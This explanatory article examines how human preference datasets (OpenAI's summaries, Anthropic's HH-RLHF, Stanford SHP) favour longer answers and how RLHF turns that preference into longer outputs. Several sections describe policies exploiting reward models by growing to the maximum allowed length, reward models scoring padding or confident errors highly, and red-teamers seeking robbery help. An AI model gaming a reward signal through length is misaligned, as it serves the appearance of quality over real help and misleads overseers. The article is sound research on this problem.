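# The preference for longer answers in separately collected human preference datasets

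## How comparisons become a reward, and how a length preference is measured

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A scoring program learns what people tend to pick from many thousands of these choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, RLHF made ChatGPT's success possible and is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on internet text.

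People who make these comparisons tend to pick the longer answer, so a chatbot trained on their choices may learn to write long answers even if nobody intended it. Five kinds of data help show how strong this tendency is: OpenAI's feedback on summaries, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, Stanford's collection of Reddit votes, comparisons that developers buy from annotation companies, and public votes on Chatbot Arena. To interpret them, readers need to know how training uses a comparison and what the usual statistics about length can and cannot detect.

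### From a comparison to a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first date the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. One model's 25-word summary describes a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his question about what they should bring and do. Another model's 28-word summary includes that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited.

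Suppose a rater picks the second. The post, the two summaries and the rater's choice make up a preference pair, in which the 28-word summary is the chosen answer and the 25-word summary is the rejected one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be correct or even good, only better than the alternative shown.

The 25-word summary came from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Developers make an SFT model by taking a model that can continue any text and training it further on examples of the task, in this case human-written summaries. RLHF starts from the SFT model.

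Next comes the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a small final layer that outputs one number. To turn scores into predictions about raters they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

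The formula uses only the difference between the scores. If the 28-word summary scores 1.2 and the 25-word summary scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the longer one has a predicted 73% chance of winning. Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 would give the same 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all pairs. The loss for this pair is 0.31. It would be 1.31 if the model had swapped the two scores.

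The Bradley-Terry formula was originally used to match players in games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find it unclear why it should also convert comparisons of text into rewards, especially when raters compare only a few of the possible answers. In practice it works well enough that most reward models use it.

In the last step the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm in the experiments on length is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Because the reward model is only an approximation of what raters want, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

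total reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the SFT model)

The average of the logarithm over the new model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training makes the model 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write the 28-word summary, the logarithm is about 3. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO with β at 0.04 and at 0.12, which would lower the summary's score of 1.2 by 0.12 and 0.36, respectively. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the model from settling on one kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

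Length can affect the reward through the labels, even though neither formula includes it. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and the reward model has found nothing else that distinguishes the two answers. Its loss is then lowest when it scores the longer answer 0.41 higher, the difference at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 60%. PPO can gain those 0.41 points on every prompt by making the answer longer. A slight preference in the labels can therefore lead PPO to lengthen every answer, limited only by the penalty.

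Later recipes add more stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some replace the reward model and PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the same kind of pairs that a reward model is trained on.

### Four measures

The table gives the lengths, in words, of the answers in ten invented pairs.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
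|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 2 | 82 | 70 | +12 |
| 3 | 110 | 90 | +20 |
| 4 | 55 | 40 | +15 |
| 5 | 130 | 112 | +18 |
| 6 | 75 | 65 | +10 |
| 7 | 98 | 78 | +20 |
| 8 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 9 | 88 | 100 | −12 |
| 10 | 102 | 390 | −288 |
| Mean | 85 | 105 | −20 |

Always choosing the longer answer would match the raters' preference in seven pairs out of ten. Singhal and colleagues use this share, the length-heuristic accuracy, to describe a dataset. Here it is 70%, and 50% would mean no overall tendency either way. The measure ignores the size of the length difference, so one extra word counts as much as three hundred. It can also hide opposite tendencies. If raters prefer long explanations and short factual answers, a dataset with equal numbers of both may come out at 50%.

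A single pair can reverse the difference in mean length. Across the same ten pairs, chosen answers average 85 words and rejected answers 105, but without pair 10 the chosen answers are about 10 words longer on average. The median difference over all ten pairs is +13.5 words. A dataset description that reports only the two means can therefore get the direction of the tendency wrong. However, the mean reflects a limit to the preference for length that the accuracy misses, since a rater rejected a 390-word answer.

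The correlation of reward with length describes the reward model, not the raters. Singhal and colleagues take eight answers to the same prompt, compute the Pearson correlation between their lengths and rewards, and average the correlations over prompts. A value of 1 means that reward rises with length in a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Comparing answers within a prompt excludes differences between prompts, some of which call for longer answers. The correlation does not give the slope, which is how much the reward rises for every hundred extra words.

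It also does not isolate length from whatever accompanies it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with typos in *RATE*. If the short answers in a test set happen to contain more typos, a reward model that dislikes typos will appear to like length, even if length has no effect on its scores. They want to measure the average change in reward when an answer becomes longer and nothing else about it changes. Pairs of answers that differ only in length do not exist, so they create approximate ones. A language model rewrites each answer to be longer, for example, and then rewrites the result to be shorter again. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. The language model corrects typos in both directions, so the effect of the correction cancels. The method assumes that such side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite,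 and that their effect on the reward adds to that of length.

A length coefficient comes from a regression that predicts which answer wins. Stiennon and colleagues gave theirs two kinds of information, which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. One can write such a regression as

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × log(length of A / length of B)

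where γ is the length coefficient. If γ is 1 and the two models are equally strong, an answer twice as long as its rival wins two times in three. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often one model would beat the other at equal length, and Chatbot Arena's style control extends the idea to formatting. The logarithm also tames outliers. Pair 10 has a gap 14 times as large as the next largest in words, but only about four times as large in logarithms. The weakness lies in what the regression leaves out. If a model's longer answers are also its more complete ones, and no term stands for completeness, γ absorbs the credit. A single γ also presumes that doubling the length is worth the same on every prompt.

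Training experiments also measure non-length reward gain, the rise in reward after RLHF that remains when one compares answers of similar length.

### Length preference and length bias

A length preference is the observed tendency of longer answers to win, whatever its cause. Length bias is the part of that preference that remains when content quality is equal. The 28-word summary of the beach post includes the facts that this is the man's first date and that he is going by bicycle. A rater who chose it for those facts would add to the length preference without being biased, while one who would have chosen it just as readily if the extra words were padding is biased.

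Researchers can hold content equal when a question has a right answer. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) collects a correct solution averaging about 171 words, a wordier version of it averaging about 477, and an incorrect solution averaging about 184. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long, though it need not be indifferent to length in general. By this standard, a reward model that gives correct solutions lower scores for being wordy also has a length bias.

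Open-ended writing offers no such anchor. In a summary, Stiennon and colleagues note, the right length depends on how one trades conciseness against coverage, so length is partly a matter of quality. The most direct attempt to pull the two apart reverses them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at different intended levels of quality, and the better document was nearly always the longer one. They then generated a new version of the worse document, aiming to make it longer than the better one by as many words as it had previously been shorter, and the same lawyers judged again. If Q is the advantage that the better document owes to everything except length, and L the advantage associated with length, then

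win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

In an invented example, a fall from 70% to 50% would make Q and L 10 percentage points each. Even then, L does not measure bias, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The lengthened document may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating it may have changed its quality in other ways.

At least four things could produce a length preference:

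- Longer answers contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality that a judge perceives into desirability, which covers matters such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which generally grows with it. Pasting the same answer three times over adds words but no information. The judge in their main experiments is a language model, so the scheme is a hypothesis about human raters.
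- Raters use length as a shortcut, taking a long answer for a careful one without checking. High agreement among raters does not rule this out, since, as Yang and colleagues observe, they may all have converged on the same surface cue.
- The instructions ask for detail. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to somebody who cannot read the post, a standard that favours coverage.
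- Better models happen to write more. Their answers then win on other merits and length goes along with them. Comparing two answers from the same model removes this cause, and Stiennon and colleagues did so in one of their analyses.

Only the shortcut is plainly a length bias, though instructions could also produce one if raters read "detailed" as "long". The causes also call for different remedies. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content, which is a bad result if the raters wanted that content.

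### What independent collection would require

Several datasets that show the same tendency are stronger evidence than one, provided that they do not share the source of the tendency. Yang and colleagues point out that pooling many individual judges' judgments recovers the right order only if the judgments are sufficiently independent and lean the right way on average, and that if the scoring criteria are wrong, everyone who applies them makes the same error. For whole datasets, independence has four parts.

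Separately collected datasets should have different raters, instructions and prompts. Different company names do not guarantee different raters, because developers hire through intermediaries. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, recruited from the freelancing platform Upwork and from two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, which can also supply other customers. The instructions should have different origins because raters who follow the same guide may reproduce its preferences more than their own. The prompts should differ because some questions are better answered at length than others. RLCD, one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues study, takes its prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, so the two datasets are not separate in this respect, although RLCD's answers and labels come from an automatic procedure.

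Finally, different models should have written the answers in each dataset. Raters can choose only between the answers they see, so if one model's long answers are thorough and another's ramble, the same rater will appear to prefer length in one dataset and dislike it in the other. Lambert reports that developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model family they are training, which helps meet this condition. The other three conditions are harder to check because developers seldom publish their instructions or say who the raters were. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

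## OpenAI's summarization feedback

OpenAI's summarization comparisons are a partial exception to the secrecy about raters and instructions. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of them, along with an excerpt from the instructions, a survey of some raters and a list of the models that produced the summaries. They also estimated how much of their result was due to length.

### Collecting the comparisons

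The posts come from a set of about 3 million that Reddit users had published with their own short summaries, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169, about two thirds of them on relationships. They required the poster's summary to be 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments) long, which is very roughly 18 to 36 words. They chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on quality. These summaries became the human-written references with which the models' summaries were compared.

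About 80 contractors rated the summaries, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they had little reason to skim. Of the 21 who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average, so for this dataset the researchers trained raters more closely. New raters judged a shared set of comparisons, and on some of them they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a common pool, which let the researchers compare raters, show them where they disagreed, and fire the weakest. For each pair, raters first wrote down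 what they thought each summary meant without having seen the post, then marked their preference on a nine-point scale.

Stiennon and colleagues found that, after training, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries written by one of the smaller models, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73%). But the training also means that the labels partly reflect the researchers' taste. If the researchers preferred longer summaries, they would have passed that preference on to the raters.

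The instructions give reasons to prefer both shorter and longer summaries. They list six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Concision, explained as being "short and to-the-point", is fifth. The accuracy criterion is whether the summary contains the same information as the post, which is easier to achieve with more words.

OpenAI had no systematic plan for pairing summaries and chose what seemed best at the time. By its own count, about 44% of the comparisons used to train the final reward model were between a model's summary and the human-written reference. About 41% were between two summaries by the same model, and the rest were between summaries by different models. Some of these models had already gone through RLHF on earlier batches of labels. For other summaries, a reward model had picked the best of up to 512 attempts. A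 length preference in the early labels could therefore have influenced the summaries that raters saw later.

### How often the longer summary won

The chosen summaries are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports mean lengths of 37.9 tokens for chosen summaries and 35.2 for rejected ones, with medians of 36 and 34, and calls the bias small. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt the whole project with open models, reports medians of 32 and 30. The gap between the medians is the same in both papers, though they probably split the text into tokens differently. Huang and colleagues also found summaries of up to 169 tokens, so the 48-token limit did not apply to everything that raters compared.

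Nobody seems to have published how often the longer summary was preferred across all the released comparisons. Singhal and colleagues instead worked with WebGPT, a set of comparisons between long answers to questions, and two other datasets. A rough guess from Park and colleagues' figures is that the longer summary was preferred about 56% of the time, assuming the lengths of the chosen and rejected summaries were independent and normally distributed.

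In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues check how often simple rules agree with their raters. One rule is to pick the longer summary. Its agreement rate is the closest published measure of the length heuristic's accuracy on this dataset, though it covers only part of the data. Both summaries in each pair come from the same model, so differences between models don't affect the rate.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Longer summary matches rater | Two raters match | Longer summary matches 6.7B reward model |
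|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model | 54.4% | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B SFT model | 56.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |
| 6.7B model after RLHF | 55.8% | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| 6.7B SFT model trained on news | 62.4% | 66.9% | 64.7% |

(1.3B and 6.7B give the size of a model in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

On Reddit posts, raters have a real but weak preference for longer summaries. A useful benchmark for its size is how well one rater predicts another, since that is about as well as any rule could be expected to do on single labels. For the two SFT models, always picking the longer summary closes between a quarter and a third of the gap between chance and a second rater's accuracy. After RLHF, it closes about half the gap, although the raters' agreement with each other is uncertain there by about 6 percentage points.

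Length predicts the raters' choices better on news articles than on Reddit posts. The SFT model trained on news wrote summaries averaging 300 characters, with a standard deviation of 103. The standard deviation for the Reddit-trained models on the same articles was roughly 30, so the news-trained model gave raters larger differences in length. Raters may also value detail more in a summary of a news article than in a summary of a Reddit post.

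A factor analysis of 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons suggests that raters disliked short summaries more than they liked very long ones. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the Hu and Song of 2024) tagged each summary with features such as its length quartile, its coverage of the post and any invented facts. Whenever raters preferred one summary to another, each feature found only in the preferred summary was credited with a win over each feature found only in the other. The longest quartile ranked eighth among the most favoured features, well behind matching the post's purpose, which ranked first. The shortest quartile was among the least favoured.

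The fitted strengths imply that "longest quartile" would beat "shortest quartile" about 71% of the time but "second-longest quartile" only 51% of the time, so extra length beyond the second-longest quartile added almost no benefit. However, these strengths do not separate length from features that vary with it. Short summaries also tended to cover very little of the post, and minimal coverage ranks right next to short length among the features that raters disliked.

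### What training did to length

OpenAI writes that raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that its models adapted by converging to "the longest allowable length", so a weak tendency in the labels had a large effect on the models. The models could not exceed that length because the limit was strict. Huang and colleagues suspect that a summary still unfinished after 48 tokens received a fixed low score in place of its reward.

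Stiennon and colleagues give numerical average lengths only for summaries of news articles, which their Reddit-trained models wrote without further training. The 6.7B model's summaries grew 38%, from 127 characters before RLHF to 175 after. The 1.3B model's grew from 138 to 166. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) report in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Google models' summaries of Reddit posts grew from 132 characters to 161 after training on the same comparisons. Park and colleagues trained a model on the comparisons with DPO, and its summaries were about twice as long as those in the data, well outside the range of lengths that raters had judged.

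Part of the growth may come from the reward model, which appears to lean further towards length than the raters did. The table above hints at this, although a single rater's choices are noisier than a reward model's, and noise alone would pull the raters' figure towards 50%. A better test used edits. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve existing summaries, and other people then compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit had made the summary longer, people preferred it 88.6% of the time and the 6.7B reward model 89.2%. When the edit had made it shorter, people still preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the reward model only 66.0%. (The paper's main text gives 76.4% and 62.6%.)

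The 12-point difference among people is hard to interpret, because the edits that added something may have been the larger improvements. The reward model accepted shorter versions even less often than people did, which is harder to justify. In another check, it scored a post's title repeated twice above the same title given once in about 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller reward model.

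### The adjustment for length

The trained models wrote longer summaries and raters liked longer summaries, so length alone might explain some of the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much by setting the length term in their regression to zero.

Raters preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to the human-written references 70% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered this to 65%, so most of the model's advantage remained.

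The paper also states that length explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7B model after RLHF and the SFT model of the same size. An SFT model about ten times the size of the 1.3B model won only 43% of its comparisons with the references, so the gap at 6.7B was probably 25 points or more. A third of that is more than the five points by which the adjustment lowered the RLHF model's score. If so, the adjustment must also have raised the SFT model's score, presumably because the SFT model's summaries were shorter than the references. How much of the gain came from length therefore depends on whether the RLHF model is compared with the human-written references or with the SFT model.

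A fall from 70% to 65% lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.23, which also gives a rough estimate of the length coefficient, γ. If the model's summaries had been 25% longer than the references, γ would be about 1, and doubling the length of a summary would double its odds of winning. If they had been 50% longer, γ would be about 0.6. Either value would matter a great deal for a chatbot free to write three times as much, but here the length limit kept the effect to a few percentage points.

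The regression assumes that each proportional increase in length has the same effect, which the factor analysis gives some reason to doubt. Stiennon and colleagues therefore also plotted quality at different lengths, and the 6.7B model beat both its SFT counterpart and the references throughout the range. They had dropped references under 24 tokens to ensure that enough of the rest were as long as the model's summaries for a fair comparison. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in their reproduction, where the PPO models outperformed the SFT models at every length. However, their judge was GPT-3.5, so their result only indirectly supports the original finding about human preferences.

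### Brevity and coverage

A preference for longer summaries is harder to explain as a desire for detail than a preference for longer chatbot answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may well want a detailed reply, so a rater who picks the longer one may be choosing what the user would have wanted. A summary, though, is supposed to be short. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" defined the task as writing the best possible summary in under 48 tokens and listed concision among the qualities to look for.

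The length limit weakens this argument, though. Most summaries were so short that they were rarely wordy, so a rater could prefer the longer of two without rewarding rambling. In a 30-word summary, a few more words may determine whether somebody's actual problem is mentioned.

The ratings of coverage support this more charitable reading. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, where coverage meant how much of the post's important information the summary included. The RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on all four, with the largest gap on coverage. Across models, coverage also correlated strongly with overall quality.

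For one of the rated posts, the longest of three summaries scored lower than a shorter one, both for coverage and overall. In the post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, was left off the week's rota and wants to know how to make amends. An 11-word summary that says only that she made a mistake and does not know what to do scored 3 for coverage and 2 overall. The 6.7B model after RLHF used 33 words to explain the mistake, its consequence and her question, and scored 6 for coverage and 5 overall. The longest summary, at 51 words, copied the opening of the post, which gives her age, her boss's age and how long she has held each job. It scored 4 for coverage and 3 overall.

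The researchers themselves examined one large preference for longer text. Raters gave the first three sentences of news articles an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries, which came from the highlights on the news sites. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the references. The length regression predicts that they would have scored 5.68 at the same length as the references, so length statistically accounts for about four fifths of the difference.

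Stiennon and colleagues then read a sample of 143 of these comparisons and examined the 20 in which raters had favoured the opening sentences by 3 points or more. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point of the article, often because its writer had assumed that readers could see the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably, but they had picked the most lopsided cases, where good reasons are easiest to find, and had trained the raters to agree with them. Even so, what the shorter text left out could explain many of these preferences, which the regression attributed to length.

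## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF)

Anthropic gave its raters little guidance, let them choose the topics and had them judge replies of widely varying length, whereas OpenAI trained its raters to agree with researchers when judging very short texts. HH-RLHF has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. On average, chosen replies are longer than rejected ones in the helpfulness part and shorter in the harmlessness part.

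### Collecting the dialogues

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers held open-ended text conversations with Anthropic's models. At each of the model's turns, the worker picked one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons.

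For the helpful part, workers asked for help with any text-only task, such as answering a question or editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, which AI developers call red-teaming. They then picked the more harmful reply. Training requires the opposite label, so the dataset marks the reply they did not pick as "chosen".

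Bai and colleagues mostly left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and reported that the instructions for the helpful part mentioned comprehensiveness along with quality and factual accuracy, while red-teamers had only harm to consider. Some of the preference for longer helpful replies may therefore come from the instructions.

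About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Anthropic also hired through Upwork, as OpenAI had. When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data collected by then, so the labels may reflect the habits of a small group. Anthropic kept workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and did not select them for agreeing with its researchers. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, workers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's trained raters on summaries.

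Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, in three stages. The first model was trained to respond as if every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Its replies were used in 44,000 helpful comparisons and 42,000 harmless ones. In the second stage, a reward model trained on those comparisons picked the best of several candidate replies, usually 16, which added 52,000 helpful comparisons but only 2,000 harmless ones. The third stage used models trained with RLHF and added 22,000 comparisons, all helpful. A reward model had therefore influenced the replies in most helpful pairs but hardly any harmless ones, so the two parts differ in how the replies were produced as well as in the question workers answered.

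Meta reused the data to train reward models, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that replies average 88 tokens in the helpful part and 46 in the harmless part, very roughly 66 and 35 words.

### Length in the two parts

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tested simple rules for predicting the labels on a tenth of the dataset. Picking the longer reply was right 52.4% of the time. The rule made no prediction for about 11% of pairs, including those with equal lengths. The same rule was right 70% of the time on MT-Bench, a small set of human comparisons between six models that include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The difference may arise because the stronger models in MT-Bench wrote more, whereas the HH-RLHF replies come from closely related models.

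The 52.4% figure combines the helpful and harmless pairs. Nearly three quarters of the pairs are helpful, so the combined figure would also be about 52% if the longer reply won 55% of helpful pairs and 45% of harmless ones.

Average lengths suggest that something like this happens. Chehbouni and colleagues report averages for the helpful part and for the whole training set, and we can estimate those for the harmless part from these. The table also includes figures for the whole dataset from Park and colleagues and from *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

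| Part | Source | Chosen (mean) | Rejected (mean) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Chehbouni and colleagues | 84.7 tokens | 76.5 tokens | +8.2 |
| Harmless | Calculated from Chehbouni and colleagues | about 39 tokens | about 50 tokens | about −11 |
| Both | Chehbouni and colleagues | 72.7 tokens | 69.6 tokens | +3.1 |
| Both | Park and colleagues | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | +3.9 |
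| Both | *Preference learning in shades of gray* | 956 characters | 940 characters | +16 |

Chosen replies are about 11% longer than rejected ones in the helpful part and about 22% shorter in the harmless part (39 versus 50 tokens). Meta's average of 46 tokens for harmless replies is close to the midpoint of those two lengths, which supports the calculation.

The figures for the whole dataset look inconsistent, mainly because the papers seem to count different things. The 956 and 940 characters probably cover whole conversations. By Meta's figures, the average conversation has about 225 tokens, or about 900 characters at roughly four characters per token, while the average reply would have only about 300 characters. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply, so counting the whole conversation doesn't change the absolute difference. That difference is 16 characters,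 or about four tokens, which matches Park and colleagues' figure. It is about 5% of the average reply's length but less than 2% of the average conversation's. The smaller disagreement between the two papers that count tokens may come from different ways of splitting text into tokens or from different selections of the data.

The rough calculation that gave 56% for OpenAI's summaries gives between 51% and 52% with Park and colleagues' figures for HH-RLHF, close to the rate Hauptvogel and colleagues counted. The gap in tokens is larger than for the summaries, but the lengths vary about five times as much.

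### Why the harmless reply may be the shorter one

Helping someone plan a robbery takes more words than refusing. Bai and colleagues note that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts. Longer refusals may be slightly more harmful than short ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 between length and judged harmfulness among 998 refusals from other models, although 96% of them received the safest possible score.

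Refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because few of the chosen harmless replies are proper refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these replies and found that only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it. The other 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. Both of these groups could lower the average length of the chosen replies. Failed replies are probably often short, and a harmful reply may do less harm if it gives less detail.

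Published refusal rates conflict. *SEAL* (2024) finds refusals in 4.8% of both chosen and rejected entries across the dataset, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports 72–73% for both. The audit fits the lower figure better, since 11.8% of the harmless part is only about 3% of the whole dataset. The higher figure may rest on a much looser definition of a refusal. Refusing could still affect raters' choices despite the equal rates for chosen and rejected entries, because refusals could win in the harmless part and lose in the helpful part.

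The collection method may also have favoured short replies. Bai and colleagues wanted their models to learn "hostage negotiation", their term for explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it, which takes more words than a plain refusal. But workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data contained little guidance on how to answer harmful requests in a sophisticated way. If the dataset had more such answers, the harmless choice might not be the shorter one.

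Because red-teamers picked the more harmful reply, the reply that workers clicked on was longer, on average, in both parts. The reversal could therefore also have come from a tendency to click on the longer text, whatever the question. Average lengths cannot distinguish this tendency from a reasoned judgement that detailed help with a crime is worse than vague help.

The reversal carries over to reward models. Singhal and colleagues trained one on the harmless part alone and found a correlation of about −0.3 between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. PPO with this reward model did not make outputs longer.

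The two parts also conflict over more than length. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one part did much worse than chance on the other. In Meta's tests, SteamSHP-XL, a reward model from the makers of Stanford's SHP, matched 67% of the helpful labels but only 34% of the harmless ones. Such small differences in length could not account for a score that low. More likely, giving people what they ask for is usually the preferred response in the helpful part and the rejected one in the harmless part.

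### From the labels to the reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to score 4,000 answers from an SFT model. Longer answers tended to score higher, even though the longer answer is labelled as preferred only slightly more often in the dataset as a whole.

In the paper's appendix, the Pearson correlation between reward and length is 0.39 for the setup based on the language model BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca. These values are moderate at best, though the paper calls the correlation strong. They appear to be calculated across answers to different prompts, which may hide a stronger relation among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues measured within-prompt correlations as high as 0.72 on WebGPT.

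Even a correlation of 0.39 seems higher than the labels justify. The BLOOMZ reward model predicts 67% of labels correctly, which is 17 points better than chance, while always picking the longer reply is only 2.4 points better. If differences in reward and length within pairs are roughly normally distributed, and the reward model's predicted probabilities are accurate, the correlation should be close to the ratio of 2.4 to 17, or about 0.14. The measured value is nearly three times as high. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and the SFT model's answers differ from those in the dataset.

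A weak preference for longer answers in the labels can therefore become a much stronger correlation between length and score in the reward model, partly because the model averages over the noise in individual choices. The rest of the increase suggests that the model also exaggerates the raters' preference for longer answers.

It may do so because the content of the replies gives it little to learn from, while differences in length remain easy to detect. A different team, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), found in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that the two replies in an HH-RLHF pair are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. They also found signs that the HH-RLHF labels are noisier than those in some other datasets.

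In one of Anthropic's tests, its reward models strongly preferred a long, thorough-looking reply with a factual error to a reply that admitted not knowing the answer. The question was how US presidential elections work. The preferred reply explained the process over several paragraphs but gave the wrong number of electors, while the other suggested a Google search. Bai and colleagues found two other confident errors of the same kind. They note that people wrote these replies, which therefore probably differed from anything the reward models had seen in training. The longer reply also looks more helpful, so the example does not isolate the effect of length.

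Training on the rewards made answers longer, most of all for Alpaca, whose setup had the lowest correlation. After PPO on HH-RLHF, Alpaca's answers grew by 34%, from 513 to 689 (apparently in characters), while LLaMA's grew by 7% and BLOOMZ's by 2%. Alpaca's reward may have risen more with each extra word, and models also differ in how readily they change. With DPO, Park and colleagues got answers about twice as long as those in the data, as they had with OpenAI's summaries.

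To reduce the bias, Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a second, smaller reward model alongside the main one. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the text's meaning, so that it would learn mostly from length and the main model would learn less from length. They discarded the smaller model before PPO. Alpaca's answers grew only to 586 characters, and human judges gave them a 57% win rate against answers from ordinary PPO, counting ties as half. In one example, a user asks which stretches to do after waking up. The model trained in the usual way describes three in 1,024 characters, while the one trained with the new method describes five in 921.

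The separation was far from complete. For BLOOMZ, the correlation fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. The second model also predicted between 56% and 67% of the labels, depending on its size, while length alone predicts only about 52%, so the model must have learned more than length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tries a more direct approach, using a small model to fit the curve that relates length to reward. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) still reports a rank correlation of 0.34 with length for a reward model it uses as a starting point.

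## Stanford Human Preferences: Reddit votes treated as comparisons

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 preferences inferred from Reddit users' votes on answers to questions posted there. Nobody hired raters, so annotation instructions and rater training cannot explain a preference for longer answers in this dataset. However, nobody knows which answers a voter read.

### From votes to preference pairs

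Stanford took the data from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. It chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value helpful answers with some objective basis. It collected up to 7,500 posts from each, starting with the 1,000 top-scoring posts of all time and searching for similar ones.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. A score is 1 plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. For each post, the dataset includes up to 50 direct replies with a score of at least 2, excluding comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's author.

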